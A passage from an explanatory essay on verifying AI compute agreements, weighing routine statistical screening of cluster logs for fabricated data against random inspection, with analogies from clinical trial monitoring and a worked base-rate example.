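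The response must also be severe enough to deter cheating. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that it covers detection but not what response would deter violations. A developer who cheats will choose the method inspectors are least likely to notice. Baker and colleagues conclude that a system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part. A better test for invented durations would therefore add little deterrence if the developer could relabel a job without much risk.

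### Should inspectors screen every log?

Software could run statistical tests on every log as it arrives. Medical researchers have proposed something similar for clinical trials. The Embassy of Good Science's *Central statistical monitoring* summarises a study that developed risk scores for fabricated data, which could reduce the need for expensive visits to trial sites. Testing only after someone becomes suspicious can also allow harm to continue. The Royal Statistical Society's *Dealing with uncertainty in medical murder cases* (2022) discusses Harold Shipman, a British doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients. Statisticians later argued that routine monitoring of deaths could have saved some of his victims.

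In a 2016 research proposal, *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication*, Hartgerink planned software that would lead to automated checks of published articles. After the experiments with fabricated psychology data, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* argued against widespread and possibly automatic use of such tools. A fixed set of tests can miss fabricated data, which may be irregular in one respect and normal in another. Genuine data can also violate a test's assumptions and produce many false alarms. Comparing the suspicious data with genuine data of the same kind is the remedy, but this is difficult to automate across many different sites.

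The disagreement is partly about what a flag leads to. Suppose 100 clusters each submit a log every month, and 12 of the year's 1,200 logs are false. The test from the start of this section would flag about 10 of the false logs and 59 genuine ones. If inspectors examined 69 logs chosen at random instead, they would expect to find fewer than one false log. Screening therefore finds about 14 times as many false logs for the same number examined, but most of the operators questioned will be honest. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a request for raw files, but it would be indefensible if a flag led to a penalty.

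The 80% and 5% in this example are assumptions, so inspectors could first run the software without acting on its results, to learn how often it flags months they have verified in other ways. They should also keep examining some logs at random, including logs that pass every test. Otherwise a developer who obtained the software could adjust a false log until it passed and be sure that nobody would examine it further.
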